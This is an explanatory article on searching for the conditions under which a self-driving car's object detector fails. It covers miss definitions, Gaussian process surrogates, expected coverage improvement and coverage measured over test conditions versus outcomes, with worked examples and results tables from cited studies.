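# Active search for the conditions in which a self-driving car's object detector fails

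## What does it mean to search for a detector's failure region?

An object detector is a program that takes an image and returns a list of the objects in it. Today it is almost always a trained neural network. In a self-driving car, the detector is part of the perception module, the software that turns sensor data into a list of nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Planning software uses this list to steer and brake, so the car does not respond to an object the detector misses unless another sensor or a later processing step supplies it. Misses tend to cluster in particular conditions. For example, a detector that finds nearly every pedestrian at noon may miss many at dusk or at long range. Engineers want to know where such conditions begin and end before the car encounters them on the road.

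A detector's failure region is the set of test conditions under which it fails, and its extent depends on how the tester defines a failure. Active search is one way to find many members of a rare class, in this case the conditions in the failure region. The tester runs tests one after another, usually in a simulator, using the results so far to choose the next one.

### What counts as a miss

For each object it locates, a detector outputs a bounding box (a rectangle around the object), a label such as "person" or "car", and a confidence between 0 and 1. The tester compares this output with the ground truth, a record of the objects actually present. The tester first discards boxes whose confidence is below a cut-off, then matches the rest to true objects by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. An unmatched object is a false negative,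 or miss, and an unmatched box is a false positive. The miss rate is the fraction of true objects that the detector misses.

Changing the confidence cut-off alone can raise the miss rate several times over. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on about 195,000 annotated pedestrians from European streets. The small general-purpose model YOLOv12-S missed 5.9% of them with the cut-off at 0, 19.8% at 0.25, 31.3% at 0.5 and 62.0% at 0.75. Over the same range, the miss rate of Cascade R-CNN, a detector trained for pedestrians, rose only from 1.2% to 10.8%. But a low cut-off also lets weak guesses through as false positives. The misses in these data also cluster. At a cut-off of 0.25, hiding a joint of the lower body raised the miss rate by 21.1 percentage points on average, while hiding part of the head raised it by 4.7.

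Whether a detection counts as a failure also depends on the matching rule. A box of the right size but shifted sideways by a third of its width has an IoU of exactly 0.5. Khoshkdahan and colleagues accept that as a match, whereas Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, require more than 0.5 and would record a miss. For 3D detectors, *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) uses the distance between centres instead of overlap, with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. A detection that is 1.5 metres off fails under the first two limits and passes under the other two.

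None of these counts distinguishes a dangerous miss from a harmless one. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a street scene with nine objects, of which the detector found five with no false alarms. Recall (the share of true objects found) was 55.6% and precision (the share of detections that are correct) was 100%, but the proposed safety score was 0 because one of the missed objects was a cyclist whom a collision would probably kill. Feifel and colleagues calculate that an automatic emergency stop from 30 km/h takes 22 metres, and they count clearly visible pedestrians within that distance separately from those beyond it. Some misses do no damage. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* that if glare hides the car ahead for one frame, object tracking will very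 likely fill the gap. To define failure, a tester therefore has to decide which objects count and how long a miss must last.

### From a driving scene to a failure region

*Pragmatic Curiosity* (Li, Parashar and colleagues, 2026) has a simple example that illustrates all the definitions. In CARLA, a driving simulator, a test car follows a lead car while a pedestrian crosses the road, and a second car is also in view. The tester can set three numbers: the braking thresholds of the test car and the lead car, each between 5 and 15 metres, and the altitude of the sun, from the horizon to directly overhead. All the possible combinations form the parameter space. Each combination is a point x, and running the simulator at x is one test.

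Each test yields six camera images, which go through the detector YOLOv3. A language model then judges, for each image, whether the detector missed an object because it was too far away and whether it missed one because the light was poor. The share of images with a distance failure is the first score and the share with a light failure is the second. The pair of scores is the outcome y, and the set of all possible pairs is the metric space. (The name refers to performance metrics. It has nothing to do with the metric spaces of mathematics.)

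Li and colleagues count an outcome as a failure when both scores reach a threshold, and they try thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. With six images per test, each kind of failure must therefore occur in at least one, three or five images. The outcomes that qualify form the target set S. If the scores run from 0 to 1, S takes up 81% of the metric space at the lowest threshold, 25% at the middle one and 4% at the highest. A test in which the detector loses a distant car in all six images, in full daylight, has the outcome (1, 0) and lies outside S at all three thresholds because its second score is 0.

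The failure region is the counterpart of S in parameter space. Writing f for the whole chain that leads from test conditions to scores, it is the set

F = { x : f(x) ∈ S }.

The tester chooses S and so knows its exact shape, but does not know F, which may be large or tiny and may consist of several separate pockets. F depends on the whole chain f, which includes the simulator and the scoring as well as the detector. Li and colleagues fix the random seed so that the same x always produces the same scene. When repeated tests at one x give different scores, the tester can average them instead of relying on a single result. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, call x a failure when its expected score reaches the threshold.

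### Why the tester cannot check everything

In principle, one could look for F by analysing the network's weights. Formal methods can prove properties of small networks, but *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) explains that networks with millions or billions of weights are generally too large for them. Testers then treat the system as a black box, which they run without using its internal workings. The same procedure fits any detector, but it cannot prove that a detector has no failures, because any finite set of passed tests could miss one. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) reports that perception testing also remains incomplete because nobody can fully specify what a perception system should do, beyond giving it a training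 set.

Testing every condition is also impractical. Zhang and colleagues describe the number of possible driving scenarios as virtually infinite, and even a coarse grid over a few parameters soon requires too many tests to run. The table shows the number of tests for 20 values per parameter and the computing time at 2 and 83 seconds per test, the speeds that Parashar and colleagues report for simulators of a walking robot and a robot arm, respectively.

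| Parameters | Tests on the grid | Time at 2 s per test | Time at 83 s per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8,000 | 4.4 hours | 7.7 days |
| 6 | 64 million | 4 years | 168 years |
| 10 | 10.24 trillion | 650,000 years | 27 million years |

Parallel machines would make the middle row feasible, but not the last row. The grid also misses any failure region that fits between neighbouring tests. With 20 values per parameter in the CARLA scene, those tests are about half a metre apart in braking distance and almost 5 degrees apart in sun altitude.

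### How covering a region differs from other validation tasks

Most work on black-box testing has had goals other than finding F. In their survey, Corso and colleagues sort the field into three tasks. Falsification looks for any x with f(x) ∈ S and can stop at the first one. Most-likely failure analysis also needs a probability density p(x) for how often each condition occurs in real driving, and it looks for the failing x with the highest p(x). Failure probability estimation computes the chance that a condition drawn from p(x) falls in F. *Algorithms for Validation*, a more recent textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, still covers falsification and probability estimation among its core techniques, along with formal methods.

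Suppose the CARLA detector failed in two separate pockets, a wide one with the sun near the horizon and a narrow one at mid-morning with long braking distances. Falsification would return one point from either pocket. Most-likely failure analysis would return the most common failing condition and so miss one pocket. A probability estimate would combine both pockets into a single number that doesn't show where the failures are. To cover the failure region, the tester needs failing tests in both pockets, spread widely enough to show how far each one extends. An engineer needs this coverage to decide which training images to collect or in which light to restrict the car.

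Covering F does not require p(x), which is often hard to obtain. Without p(x), though, the result doesn't show how often the detector would fail in actual driving, since a pocket of failures that fills a tenth of the parameter space may account for almost none of the driving. Corso and colleagues discuss a different kind of coverage, as a rule for when to stop testing. Their measures capture how evenly the tests fill the entire space of possible tests (or of reachable states), and for a rare failure most of those tests would land where the detector works well.

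### The search loop

Searches of this kind usually share one procedure, which comes from Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods for finding the best input to an expensive function. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) gives it in its general form:

1. Run a small number of initial tests, spread over the parameter space.
2. Fit a surrogate model, a cheap statistical stand-in for f, to the results.
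3. Score candidate conditions with an acquisition function, which converts the surrogate's predictions into a measure of how useful each test would be.
4. Run the candidate with the highest score.
5. Add the result to the data, refit the surrogate, and return to step 3 until the budget runs out.

The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process. It rests on the assumption that similar conditions give similar scores, and a function called the kernel, k(x, x′), sets how strongly the scores at x and x′ vary together. Kernels in common use fall towards zero as the two points move apart, over a distance known as the length scale. For one score and n completed tests, the Gaussian process predicts a normal distribution at any untested x, with mean and variance

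μ(x) = m + k(x)ᵀ (K + vI)⁻¹ (y − m)

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + vI)⁻¹ k(x).

Here m is the average score assumed before any test, y is the list of observed scores, K is the n-by-n table of kernel values between the tested points, k(x) lists the kernel values between x and those points, v is the variance of the noise in a test, and I is the identity matrix. The mean starts at m and shifts according to how far the earlier scores lay from m, with nearby tests weighing most. The variance starts at its value before testing and shrinks as tests accumulate around x. The second formula does not include the observed scores, so once the kernel is fixed, uncertainty depends on where the tester has tested and not on the results.

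From these two numbers follows the chance that x is a failure. *ProEval* (2026), a method for testing generative AI, defines it as the probability that the score reaches the threshold λ given the data D so far, and for a Gaussian process this is

P(f(x) ≥ λ | D) = Φ( (μ(x) − λ) / σ(x) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

For example, if the assumed average score is 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the threshold is 0.5, every condition has a 16% chance of failing before any test. Suppose one noise-free test then returns a score of 0.8. For a candidate whose score has a correlation of 0.8 with the tested one (about two-thirds of a length scale away, for the common squared-exponential kernel), the mean rises to 0.68, the standard deviation drops to 0.18 and the chance of failure becomes 84%. For a candidate with a correlation of 0.1,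 roughly two length scales away, the mean is 0.26, the standard deviation barely changes and the chance of failure is 21%. If there are two scores, as in the CARLA scene, and each has an independent Gaussian process, the chance that both reach the threshold is the product of the two probabilities. The normal distribution is only an approximation here, since it gives some probability to scores below 0 and above 1.

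If the acquisition function were simply this probability, each new test would go right beside a failure already found. Something similar can happen in practice. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) describes searches of a simulated driving function with two separate critical zones, each search starting from 15 initial runs. Some searches used probability of improvement, an acquisition function that rates a candidate by its chance of beating the most critical result so far. These searches missed at least one zone in five of ten repetitions with a continuous score (the car's largest sideways displacement) and in two of ten with a discrete one, though ten repetitions is a small sample. Despite the worse result with continuous scores, the paper concludes that they produce the more meaningful surrogate. The misses are therefore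 probably due more to the acquisition function, which favours places that already look bad, than to the type of score.

Gaussian process surrogates work poorly with many parameters and many tests, as Corso and colleagues note. The matrix K + vI grows with every result, and the computation needed to invert it grows with roughly the cube of the number of tests. Parashar and colleagues, whose driving scenarios take 384 numbers to describe, use a neural network as the surrogate instead. A Gaussian process can also miss a pocket of failures much narrower than the length scale, because a few tests around it that the detector passes will lead the surrogate to predict, with high certainty, that there are no failures there.

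Researchers can rarely measure how much an adaptive search misses, because doing so requires running the full grid that the search was meant to avoid. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) reports such a measurement, though for a vehicle controller rather than a detector, and with success as the rare outcome. The grid had about 1,150 points, few enough to run them all. A search that started at the grid's corners and then traced the zone of successes used 55% of the points and found 181 of the 195 successful trials. It missed two isolated islands of success, at combinations of settings where 12.5% and 2.1% of trials succeeded. The search had sampled 36 points at one combination and 32 at the other, and all of them failed.

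## How can a search aim to cover a region instead of finding one failure?

A search for the worst case targets only the conditions where the detector's miss rate is highest. If the miss rate peaks at 0.9 in one region and 0.7 in another, finding the second region adds nothing to the search's result, even though both peaks are well above a failure threshold of 0.5. Later tests cluster around the worst failure found so far, and each may differ from the last by only a degree of sun altitude or a few centimetres of braking distance.

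Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer observe in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) reports the same tendency in adaptive stress testing, which looks for the most likely way to make a driving policy fail. Adding a reward for trajectories that differed from earlier ones produced more diverse failures. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) warns that two failing scenes may differ only in the angle of a piece of luggage.

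A count of failures can overstate the variety of problems a search has found, even after exact duplicates are removed. *Dynasto* (2026), a method for finding failures of simulated driving systems, produced roughly 200 unique failures, which clustering reduced to about 12 patterns per system.

### Why counting failures is not enough

One alternative is to reward a search for every failure it finds instead of only for the worst. Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying*, formulate active search this way. There is a finite set of items, some of them belong to a rare class of targets, and it costs one test to find out whether an item is a target. The utility of the collected data D is the number of targets found,

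u(D) = Σ yᵢ,

where yᵢ is 1 if test i found a target and 0 otherwise. The best policy chooses each test to maximise the expected count at the end of the budget. When only one test remains, this means picking the item with the highest probability of being a target. Planning further ahead soon becomes expensive, so a common shortcut is to treat every test as if it were the last. This is one-step active search.

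Active search is very good at collecting targets. Garnett and colleagues tested it on a citation network of 38,079 papers, of which 2,198 came from the machine learning conference NIPS. Starting from one known NIPS paper, a policy that planned one step ahead found an average of 167 others in 500 tests, over ten repetitions. Policies that planned two and three steps ahead found 180 and 187, while random search would find about 29.

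Counting failures gives full credit for near-copies. If a detector fails with the sun at 9 degrees, a second failure at 9.1 degrees counts as much as finding a separate region of failures. Planning ahead can make this worse, as an example from Garnett and colleagues shows. The search can test two of three conditions. Two of the conditions are linked, with a 30% chance that both are failures and a 70% chance that neither is. The third is independent and has a 40% chance of being a failure. These probabilities are illustrative. A one-step policy tests the third condition first and then one of the linked pair, for an expected count of 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. A two-step policy starts with one of the linked pair. If that test finds a failure, the policy tests the other and is certain to find a second. If not, it tests the third condition. The expected count is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.88.

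The two-step policy does better because it seeks out items that share a label. Garnett and colleagues prove that the advantage of looking further ahead can be arbitrarily large, and their proof relies on ever larger clumps of such items. This suits a search for fraudsters, where each one caught has value. But when the goal is to map a detector's failures, a clump of conditions that always fail together is one finding, and most of the tests run on it are wasted.

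Nguyen and Garnett (2022), in *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery*, demonstrate the problem on a square with five target regions, one in each corner and one in the centre. A leading counting policy found many targets but took too many from the centre, where they were most common and easiest to identify. Nguyen and Garnett instead sort targets into classes and reduce the reward for each further find in a class. The total reward for m finds in a class is log(m + 1), so the first find adds 0.69 and the tenth adds 0.095. This requires every test to reveal the class of its result. A tester could use failure types as classes, such as "too dark" and "too far away", but the separate pockets of a failure region are unlabelled, and nobody knows beforehand how many there are.

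### Constraint active search

*Beyond the Pareto Efficient Frontier* (Malkomes, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) uses distance between conditions instead of classes. The work grew partly out of a project on nanostructured glass, in which materials scientists wanted varied designs that all met certain limits on reflection. They wanted variety because manufacturing is imprecise and some properties, such as durability, can only be measured on a finished piece. The method is called constraint active search because each outcome only has to pass a threshold, and exceeding it adds no value.

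Malkomes and colleagues search for good designs and write S for the set of all designs that pass. For a detector, the thresholds define failure instead, so the corresponding set is the failure region F, and the rest of the mathematics stays the same.

The method starts from a distance d between test conditions and a radius r, the resolution. The coverage neighbourhood of a condition x is the ball

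N_r(x) = { x′ : d(x, x′) < r }.

The tester treats any further test inside this ball as redundant. For the set X of all conditions tested so far, the covered part of the parameter space is the union of their balls,

N_r(X) = ⋃ N_r(x), taken over all x in X,

and the utility of the data is the volume of failure region inside this union:

u(D) = Vol( N_r(X) ∩ F ).

The volume is a length with one parameter and an area with two. A union counts overlapping balls only once, so ten failures at almost the same condition cover hardly more volume than one.

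The tester doesn't know F, so the search has to work with an expected value. Expected coverage improvement (ECI) is the expected gain in utility from testing a candidate x:

α(x | D) = E[ Vol( (N_r(x) ∩ F) \ N_r(X) ) ].

A candidate's value is the expected amount of failure region inside the ball around it, excluding any part that earlier balls already cover. The search tests the candidate with the highest value. Early on, many candidates often tie, and the search then chooses the one farthest from all earlier tests.

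The expectation is easier to compute than it looks. An expected volume equals the integral of the probability that each point belongs to the region, so

α(x | D) = ∫ P(f(x′) ∈ S | D) dx′, over the part of N_r(x) outside N_r(X),

where S is again the target set of failing outcomes. The probability inside the integral is the one that the Gaussian process surrogate already supplies. How strongly the outcomes at neighbouring points vary together affects the spread of the possible gain but not its expected value.

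The union in the formula runs over all tested conditions, including those the detector passed. A passed test just outside a failure region therefore makes a strip of failures up to r wide count as covered, even if no failing test lies in it. In *Achieving Diversity in Objective Space for Sample-Efficient Search of Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2022), Lee, Cheng and McCourt, who also worked on the original method, instead describe ECI as favouring designs distinct from earlier *satisfactory* ones (here, failures), which would leave the area around a passed test uncovered.

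### Estimating the integral

The uncovered part of a ball usually has an irregular shape, so integrating over it exactly is impractical. Malkomes and colleagues instead spread a pool of points over the parameter space and add up the failure probabilities of those that lie inside the candidate's ball and outside all earlier ones. This works when the points are close together compared with r. If each parameter runs from 0 to 1 and r is 0.05, a pool of 10,000 points puts about five in each ball when there are three parameters, but leaves nearly every ball empty when there are six.

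Sampling inside the ball avoids this problem:

1. Draw M points at random from the ball around the candidate.
2. Discard those within r of any earlier test, and those outside the parameter space.
3. Read the failure probability of each remaining point from the surrogate.
4. Add up these probabilities, divide by M, and multiply by the volume of the ball.

Step 4 divides by the original M, so the discarded points count as zeros. All full balls have the same volume, so the final multiplication does not affect the ranking of candidates. None of these steps runs the simulator, but they take longer as tests accumulate because step 2 compares every sampled point with every earlier test.

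### An example with sun altitude

Suppose the only test condition is the sun's altitude, scaled so that 0 is the horizon and 1 is directly overhead. With r = 0.05, each test covers 4.5 degrees on either side. The tester already knows of one failure at 0.10, so the interval from 0.05 to 0.15 is covered. There are three candidates for the next test. For simplicity, the failure probability is the same throughout the uncovered part of each candidate's interval.

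| Candidate | Its interval | Uncovered length | Local failure probability | Expected new coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.07 to 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.019 |
| 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.070 |
| 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

One-step active search would test 0.12, the most likely failure, but ECI picks 0.22 because four-fifths of the interval around 0.12 is already covered. The sampling estimate gives the same figures. Of 1,000 points drawn around 0.12, about 200 fall outside the covered interval. Their probabilities sum to 190, so the estimate for 0.12 is 190 / 1,000 × 0.10 = 0.019.

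By the table's figures, a candidate whose interval is wholly uncovered beats 0.12 once its failure probability exceeds 19%. ECI will therefore choose a test with a 20% chance of failure over one that is nearly certain to fail. But it would not choose 0.60 over 0.22 unless the failure probability at 0.60 rose above 70%. The search will not test a distant pocket of failures that the surrogate rates as unlikely until it has covered the more promising areas.

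Suppose the detector fails everywhere from 0 to 0.30. Tests at 0.10 and 0.22 find two failures and together cover a length of 0.20, or 67% of that range. Tests at 0.10 and 0.12 also find two failures, but together they cover only 0.12, or 40%.

Another measure of spread, which does not depend on r, is the fill distance. It is the largest distance from any point of the failure region to its nearest test:

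FILL(X, F) = sup over x in F of the smallest d(x, xⱼ), with xⱼ in X.

The fill distance is the greatest distance from any point in the region to its nearest test. For tests at 0.10 and 0.22, the point farthest from its nearest test is the horizon, and the fill distance is 0.10. For tests at 0.10 and 0.12, that point is 0.30, and the fill distance is 0.18. If the fill distance is below r, the tests have covered the whole region.

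### How ECI performed in experiments

Malkomes and colleagues compared ECI with six other methods on eleven problems, repeating each run 20 times. Two were random search and one-step active search. A third, the straddle heuristic, concentrates on the region's boundary. A fourth, a form of Bayesian optimisation, searched for the best trade-offs between outcomes, and it did better on the quality of those trade-offs than on coverage. The last two used entropy, a measure of uncertainty. One chose candidates whose membership of the region was most uncertain, and the other favoured candidates that were both likely to be inside the region and hard to predict.

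The table gives averages for the four problems the paper reports in its main text: a synthetic engineering design task, the glass simulation, locating a source of brain activity from electrical readings on the scalp, and designing magnetic coils for a fusion device. None of the paper's problems involved a detector. Each cell lists results for random search, one-step active search and ECI, in that order. Coverage recall is the share of the region's volume that the tests covered.

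| Problem | Parameters | Points found in the region | Fill distance | Coverage recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering design | 4 | 24 / 102 / 101 | 0.34 / 0.60 / 0.27 | 0.14 / 0.18 / 0.73 |
| Glass | 4 | 22 / 157 / 56 | 108 / 212 / 35 | 0.42 / 0.60 / 1.00 |
| Brain activity | 6 | 4 / 31 / 8 | 0.38 / 0.48 / 0.38 | 0.58 / 0.50 / 0.79 |
| Fusion coils | 9 | 11 / 13 / 31 | 1.02 / 1.01 / 0.90 | 0.19 / 0.20 / 0.65 |

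The glass problem most clearly shows the difference between finding many good designs and covering the region. One-step active search found almost three times as many good designs as ECI but left 40% of the region uncovered, and its largest gap, or fill distance, was wider than random search's. ECI covered the whole region with 56 good designs, and its fill distance of 34.9 was just under the problem's radius of 35. In the brain problem, random search found only four points in the region but had better recall than one-step active search, which found 31. This is possible because passed tests just outside the region also cover part of it.

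The fusion problem is an exception, because ECI found more than twice as many points there as the method designed to collect them. This is probably because the early surrogate was poor with nine parameters, and a search that always picks the most probable candidate can stay stuck near the first points it finds.

ECI had the best recall on all four problems, but recall is ECI's own utility divided by the volume of the region, so ECI ought to do well on it. Fill distance is a more independent test, and ECI's lead on it is smaller. ECI was clearly best on glass and fusion coils, and level with random search on brain activity. On engineering design, both entropy methods did slightly better, with fill distances of 0.24 and 0.26 against ECI's 0.27. On glass, one of the entropy methods also reached a recall of 0.98 while finding 121 good designs, so a tester who wanted many good designs as well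 as coverage might have preferred it.

The paper also proves that ECI is the best choice for its utility when only one test is left. Over a long run, the tests fill the region ever more densely. The fill distance never exceeds four times the smallest value achievable with the same number of tests, and this factor falls to two after enough tests. The fill-distance results assume that the region is fixed and known, so they show that ECI spreads tests well over a region once the surrogate has identified it. They don't guarantee that the search will find an undiscovered pocket within a given budget.

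### What ECI assumes

ECI takes all its probabilities from the surrogate. In the sun example, if an overconfident surrogate gives the conditions around 0.60 a failure probability of 0.001, their expected new coverage is 0.0001, and the search will test almost everything else first. ECI has no separate term for reducing uncertainty, so it tests uncertain conditions only when their failure probability is fairly high or when earlier tests have covered the more promising ones.

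When a failure requires two bad scores at once, Malkomes and colleagues multiply the separate probabilities. This adds another source of error because it assumes that the prediction errors are independent. If each score has a 50% chance of reaching its threshold, the product is 25%. But if both scores tend to rise together in dusk scenes, the true chance could be as high as 50%, and ECI would undervalue those scenes by half.

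The method also needs a meaningful measure of distance between conditions. If the tester scales every parameter of the CARLA scene from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.05 treats half a metre of braking distance as equal to 4.5 degrees of sun altitude, which has no physical basis. The effect of a fixed step also varies across a parameter's range. Ignoring the atmosphere, raising the sun from 4.5 to 9 degrees doubles the direct light falling on level ground, while raising it from 81 to 85.5 degrees adds about 1%. Malkomes and colleagues acknowledge that parameters may need different precision and that categories have no obvious place in the scheme. Clear weather, rain and fog, for example, are not points on a scale. Distant conditions can also produce nearly identical outcomes, so Lee and colleagues and, more recently, Siam, Liu and Liu (2026) in *Multi-Objective Coverage via Constraint Active Search*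 measure coverage over outcomes instead.

The tester must fix r before the search, ideally from the known precision of the simulator or the process under study. As r shrinks towards zero, the balls around different conditions stop overlapping, so every untested candidate adds the same new volume and ECI ranks them only by failure probability. ECI then becomes one-step active search and can choose near-copies of conditions already tested. With a large r, such as r = 0.5 in the sun example, a single test at 0.50 would count as covering the entire range.

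### A radius that shrinks during the search

When the right radius is unknown, Malkomes and colleagues suggest starting with a large one, perhaps 10% of the greatest distance in the parameter space, and reducing it as the search proceeds. In *Bayesian Active Search on Parameter Space*, Diaz, Cerro and colleagues (2024) tried a shrinking radius in a search for settings of a particle physics theory, with eight free parameters, that could explain a possible new particle with a mass of about 95 GeV. A setting had to satisfy five conditions at once, and each setting took about two minutes to check.

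Their search follows the same loop as the original, with a Gaussian process for each of the five outcomes and ECI as the acquisition function. The main change is that it runs 30 tests per round, while Malkomes and colleagues run one. In each round, an optimiser calculates ECI for 2,500 candidates, and the search draws a batch from them at random, favouring those with high values. Batches suit a tester who can run many machines in parallel, but a batch drawn this way can contain near-identical candidates.

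The search found 1,636 settings that satisfied all five conditions in 3,240 evaluations. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard random-walk method, found 25 in the same number of evaluations. Diaz and colleagues caution that the comparison may not be entirely fair, because the random walk is designed to sample a whole probability distribution, which requires long runs.

These figures also count successes, not the volume covered. The radius fell from 0.01 to 0.000001. If those are fractions of each parameter's range, even 3,240 balls of the largest size would cover only about a trillionth of the eight-dimensional space. At such a small radius, ECI is close to one-step active search. So the result is good evidence that a surrogate can guide a search to a rare region, but weak evidence that the search covered that region.

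Diaz and colleagues also ran a simpler test with two parameters, in which they could compare the search with the true region. Over ten runs of about 2,200 evaluations each, an average of 2,090 points satisfied the conditions, compared with 338 for the random walk. Yet in one of the three runs they illustrate, the search never found a small segment of the region. They explain that sections missed early, while the radius is still large, are likely to remain missed once the search starts filling in what it has found. For a detector, such a segment could be a narrow range of sun angles at which it fails to detect pedestrians.

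The same weakness makes a search that finds nothing harder to interpret. When Diaz and colleagues required the theory to match three experimental signals together, no setting qualified, which they took to suggest that the theory cannot explain all three within the ranges they searched. They may be right, but a method that can miss part of a region when searching two parameters could also miss a small region when searching eight.

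## Should coverage be measured over test conditions or over outcomes?

ECI treats two tests as redundant when their conditions are close. A search can instead treat them as redundant when their outcomes are close. The two rules often give different results, because very different conditions can produce the same score, and a small change in conditions can change the score. The table shows four invented tests, all counted as failures because their miss rates are at least 0.5.

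| Test | Sun altitude | Distance to pedestrian | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2° | 15 m | 0.95 |
| B | 60° | 80 m | 0.95 |
| C | 8° | 15 m | 0.55 |
| D | 7° | 15 m | 0.85 |

Suppose sun altitude runs from 0 to 90 degrees and distance from 0 to 100 metres, and the tester rescales both to run from 0 to 1. Over test conditions, with r = 0.05, test B covers a whole new ball after A, while D adds only 14% of a ball after C. Over outcomes, with δ = 0.05, B adds nothing after A, while D covers a whole new interval of miss rates after C.

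Quite different weather can lead to similarly poor scores for a real detector. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports that dense fog and low light, combined with heavier occlusion, significantly worsened YOLOv8's detections in CARLA. Small changes to an image can also change a detector's output a lot. *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) ran an early version of YOLO on two image crops shifted by one pixel and got very different boxes and confidences. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (2019), two other detectors lost 12 to 15 points of mean average precision, a standard accuracy score, on slightly changed video frames. The detectors in these 2019 papers are old, and a miss rate averaged over many frames should jump less than a single detection does.

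### The case for test conditions

Engineers can act on conditions, but they can't work out from a miss rate of 0.95 whether to collect more images at dusk or keep the car off the road in fog. Cheng, Malkomes and McCourt (2020), in *Constraint active search for experimental design*, found the same difficulty with nanostructured glass. They fitted surrogate models to 500 simulated designs and used them to predict the reflection of 10,000 random designs. The designs with the best predicted trade-offs between two kinds of reflection were scattered across the parameter space, so choosing a trade-off did not identify a particular design.

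Malkomes and colleagues wanted varied designs because manufacturing is imprecise and some properties are unknown until later. Both reasons also apply to detectors. Real dusk never matches simulated dusk exactly, so a failure found in simulation is more likely to occur in real conditions if it lies deep inside a wide failing region than if it lies at the edge. A tester who scored only misses may also decide later that false alarms matter, and tests from varied conditions are then more useful than tests with varied miss rates.

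A further argument is that distinct conditions suggest distinct causes. A and B probably need different repairs, such as more dusk images for A and a sharper camera for B. But distance between conditions is only a rough guide to cause. Fog at noon and clear air at dusk are far apart, yet both could hide a pedestrian by lowering contrast. *Dynasto*, which compares crashes by the cars' relative positions and speeds just before impact, warns that even two cut-in manoeuvres with slightly different sideways offsets may look like separate failures.

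To count causes, researchers usually group the failing images. *CAFD* (2026) extracts visual features from each failing image with a neural network, clusters the images by those features, and counts each cluster as one fault. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) also counts faults by clustering and calls the result an approximation. The approximation can be good. In *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023), the best of 99 clustering procedures recovered 96.7% of the failure scenarios when all were equally common, and on average 94.3% of the images in a cluster shared one scenario. This method needs the images, so a search that uses only the sun altitude and the miss rate can't group failures this way.

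### The case for outcomes

The tester defines failure by thresholds on scores, so the target set S lies in metric space. A result's position in that space also shows how severe the failure is. A detector that misses a pedestrian in 55% of frames may still give the car enough detections to track the pedestrian, while one that misses 95% probably doesn't. With several scores, the position also shows the type of failure, such as misses in one score and false alarms in another.

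Siam and colleagues base their argument on drug discovery, where chemically different molecules often have identical profiles. A search that tests a wide variety of molecules can therefore use much of its testing budget to find the same result repeatedly. The equivalent for a detector would be a hundred failing tests, each in different weather, that all have a miss rate of 1.

Spreading tests over conditions can also leave most outcomes unseen. *BEACON* (Tang, Chakrabarty and Paulson, 2024) uses a test problem with six inputs and two outputs, in which most inputs give outcomes near the centre of the range. A search that looked for outcomes far from earlier ones reached nearly 80% of the 100 cells into which the outcomes were divided, while competing methods reached less than roughly 40%. That search has no target outcomes, so it explores good outcomes as readily as bad ones.

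### Diversity in objective space

Lee and colleagues combined spread over outcomes with failure thresholds. They call the outcomes "objective space", which here means metric space. Their acquisition function, the likelihood of metric satisfaction (LMS), is the probability that a test's outcome y falls in the target set and at least δ from every earlier outcome:

LMS(x) = P( y ∈ S and d(y, yⱼ) ≥ δ for every earlier yⱼ | D ).

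To estimate it, the search draws many possible outcomes from the surrogate's prediction at x and takes the fraction that meet both requirements.

Lee and colleagues point out two difficulties that don't arise in parameter space. The tester knows the conditions x of a candidate test but can only predict its outcome y, so a test meant to fill a gap may repeat an old outcome. Outcomes also bunch together, because a large part of the parameter space may lead to similar scores.

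They compared LMS with random search, ECI and a form of Bayesian optimisation that looks for the best trade-offs. The table gives medians over ten trials, in the order random search, Bayesian optimisation, ECI and LMS. Fill distance is now the largest gap between outcomes, and its units differ from row to row.

| Problem | Tests | Fill distance over outcomes | Tests that met the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
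| Synthetic functions | 30 | 4.31 / 11.4 / 4.84 / 2.61 | 2 / 27 / 20 / 21 |
| Engineering design | 50 | 7.18 / 2.53 / 10.01 / 1.50 | 5 / 32 / 45 / 33 |
| Fusion coils | 100 | 37.62 / 31.31 / 32.66 / 30.79 | 7 / 30 / 32 / 20 |

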